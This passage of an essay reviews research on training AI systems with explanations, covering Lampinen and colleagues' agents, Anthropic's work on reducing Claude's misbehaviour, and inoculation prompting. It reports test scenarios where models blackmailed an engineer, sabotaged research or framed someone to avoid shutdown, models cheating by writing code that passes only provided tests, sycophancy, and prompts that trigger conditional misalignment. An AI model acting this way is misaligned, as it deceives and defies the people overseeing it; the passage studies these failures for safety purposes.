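The wand task described earlier comes from the 2022 paper. Each episode had four rounds, and the rewarded feature changed from episode to episode. In the first three rounds, the agent could use the wand to change one feature of one object. No object was unique at first, so the agent had to make one unique and then pick it up to see if it earned a reward. In the last round the wand no longer worked, and the agent had to choose among an object with a unique colour, one with a unique shape and one with a unique texture.

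A correct choice earned 1 point in the early rounds and 10 in the last. An agent that guessed among the three objects in the last round would get 3.3 points on average, so finding out the right feature first added another 6.7 points. Despite this incentive, agents trained without explanations failed to learn the task, while agents that predicted explanations learned it. They succeeded even in the harder version, where objects started in matching pairs and the agent had to change one object to make its partner unique, then pick up the partner.

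In this experiment, the explanations identified the feature that determined the reward, with sentences such as "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". During testing, the agent had to find that feature by running its own experiments. It had therefore learned from the explanations how to find out what earns the reward, which is more useful than the answer for any one episode.

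In the same 2023 paper as their experiments with causal graphs, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the work with agents that learned only by imitating an expert. The explanations that the agents learned to predict again determined which of the confounded features they followed. The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four example episodes, in which the feature that counted was always one of two. The model then had to experiment and choose in an episode where a third feature counted. It could do this if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, but not if they showed only the actions and results.

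Explanations don't always help a network. Lampinen and colleagues cite Hase and Bansal, who found in 2021 that having a model predict explanations did not improve its performance on language tasks, and Tulli and colleagues, who found no benefit from explanations in a simple reinforcement learning task. In the successful experiments, a program that knew the right answer wrote every explanation, and the agents needed a great many because they were also learning the language.

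### Reasons in the training of a language model

A large language model already knows the language, so its developers can give it much richer explanations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such explanations to correct a fault in its Claude models. In tests with fictional scenarios, an AI agent could serve its goal or avoid being shut down by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the wrong action in 22% of cases.

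Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was mostly a gap in training. Nearly all of the earlier safety training consisted of chats in which the model never used software tools on its own. More than one disposition can produce good behaviour in a chat, and in the new setting the model seems to have reverted to the behaviour its training text led it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. In one of the tests, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

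The researchers first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model to imitate only the responses in which the AI behaved well. They then produced a better set of responses by adding instructions about values to the prompt, and removed those instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets, but in the second it more often discussed the ethics of its choice. In a third approach, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

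| Training data | Misaligned choices in the tests |
|---|---|
| **No extra training** | 22% |
| **Good actions in similar dilemmas, about 30 million tokens** | 15% |
| **Good actions with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens** | about 3% |
| **The same, about 85 million tokens** | about 1% |
| **Advice to users, 3 million tokens** | about 1% |
| **Advice to users, without the final rewrite** | 19% |

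The second row is surprising because the model still gave in about two thirds as often as before, even after seeing about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down a very similar temptation. The advice conversations worked far better with much less data, although the AI in them wasn't tempted by anything. They also produced the best overall score on a broader set of automated tests.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their data support this, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The best instructions told the AI to admit uncertainty, be open about what it was doing, keep to established rules and leave final decisions to people. Responses written under those instructions would differ from the others in character and tone, as well as in giving reasons. In the final rewrite of the advice, Claude revised each response to fit Anthropic's constitution,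 which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. That step could have changed almost anything about the responses, including their character and tone. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, since the researchers got similar results for some of the sets after cutting them all to 8,000 examples. To isolate the effect of the reasons, someone could delete only the reasons from the best responses and train on what was left.

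The advice also added variety. An AI that declines to blackmail anyone in 10,000 similar stories may be acting on a principle, or it may only have learned how to respond to that type of story. Advice about someone else's copyright dispute is much better explained by a principle. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

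Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories could describe a character's motives as well as its actions. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments, and the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### Asking for the wrong behaviour

Sometimes developers know that the training data rewards bad behavior but lack the resources to fix it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) proposes changing the prompts instead. If the training examples contain code that cheats by passing only the provided tests, the developer adds an instruction to each training prompt asking for such code. After training, the developer leaves the instruction out, and the model cheats less than it would have if trained without the instruction.

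The instruction explains the behaviour, so examples that would otherwise suggest that the model is the sort of system that cheats suggest instead that it does what people ask.

A simple calculation shows why this might work. Suppose a model cheats with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s is a score that training adjusts. Each example of cheating raises the score in proportion to 1 − p. If the model would cheat 20% of the time, 1 − p is 0.8. If an instruction has already raised that rate to 90%, 1 − p is only 0.1, because the model has little left to learn from the example. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions worked better if they made the untrained model misbehave more.

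The same reasoning predicts an opposite effect for good behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues report one. When they put an instruction to stop at nothing before responses in which the AI behaved well, training on those responses reduced misbehaviour more than it did without the instruction. Presumably the model had more to learn from good behaviour because it was less expected after such an instruction.

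*Inoculation Prompting* tested the method on problems including cheating and sycophancy. Later researchers have applied it to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inoculates the model before it sees the harmful examples, in this case examples of risky advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 49% to 21% on questions like those in training and from 41% to 17% on other questions. Inoculation prompting did better on questions like those in training and about as well on the others.

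But an inoculated model may still show the bad behaviour under some prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code while its prompt described it as a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, some other prompts, including a harmless one, made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained to write secure code. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculating phrase as a trigger that a user could reintroduce, either word for word or in paraphrase. As a repair, it tests training the model to answer prompts that contain the phrase as it would answer them without it.

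These failures make sense if inoculation deliberately confounds two goals. When every training prompt asks for cheating, a model whose goal is to cheat and one whose goal is to follow instructions give the same answers, so the designer relies on the model's inductive bias to favour obedience. The model can also learn something in between, such as behaving badly whenever a prompt resembles the training prompts, which would fit the training data just as well.

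### The explainer's choice

An obvious objection to all of these methods is that they pass on whatever goal the explainer has in mind. Unlike an experiment, which can surprise the person who designed it, an explanation contains only what the explainer already believes. Lampinen and colleagues' agents would follow texture as readily as shape if the explanations pointed to it, and no result in training could have shown that texture was the wrong choice.

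The Bayesian learner began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the end of the level. Suppose an explainer that is right 90% of the time tells it that the coin earns the reward. The learner multiplies its odds by 0.1/0.9, which gives 4 to 9, so it is now 69% sure of the coin. If the explainer is right only half the time, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Repeating the explanation in every level adds no evidence, because an explainer that is mistaken would repeat the same mistake. Levels with the coin moved would keep adding evidence.

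For choosing a goal, though, this dependence on the explainer is partly an advantage, because the designer is the authority on what they want. When the reward comes from human approval, experiments can reveal only what people approve of, including answers that flatter them. The designer can explain that the answer should be true even when people would prefer another one. The designer may still be wrong about what to ask for or fail to express it, just as the theory behind the pail-shaped cup omitted the fact that people have to drink from cups.

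A model may also learn to recite the reasons without acting on them. Lampinen and colleagues' network produced its moves and its sentences through separate outputs, so its design did not guarantee that they would agree. The researchers tested the agents with the features separated and found that the moves and sentences mostly agreed.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether models were only reciting their constitutional documents by comparing models trained on different sets of them. Models that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but more or better documents could improve memory and behaviour separately. The researchers also found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, so the model could describe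 the character without fully identifying with it.

Explanations are also less effective when the reward favours the proxy than when it is neutral. In the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analysed, β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose good explanations have cut a model's rate of agreeing with mistaken users from 20% to 5%, but agreeing answers still score 1 point more than corrections. Training then raises the rate to 28% with β = 2 and to 74% with β = 4. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. They say developers will also need a way to make the rewards agree with the constitution.
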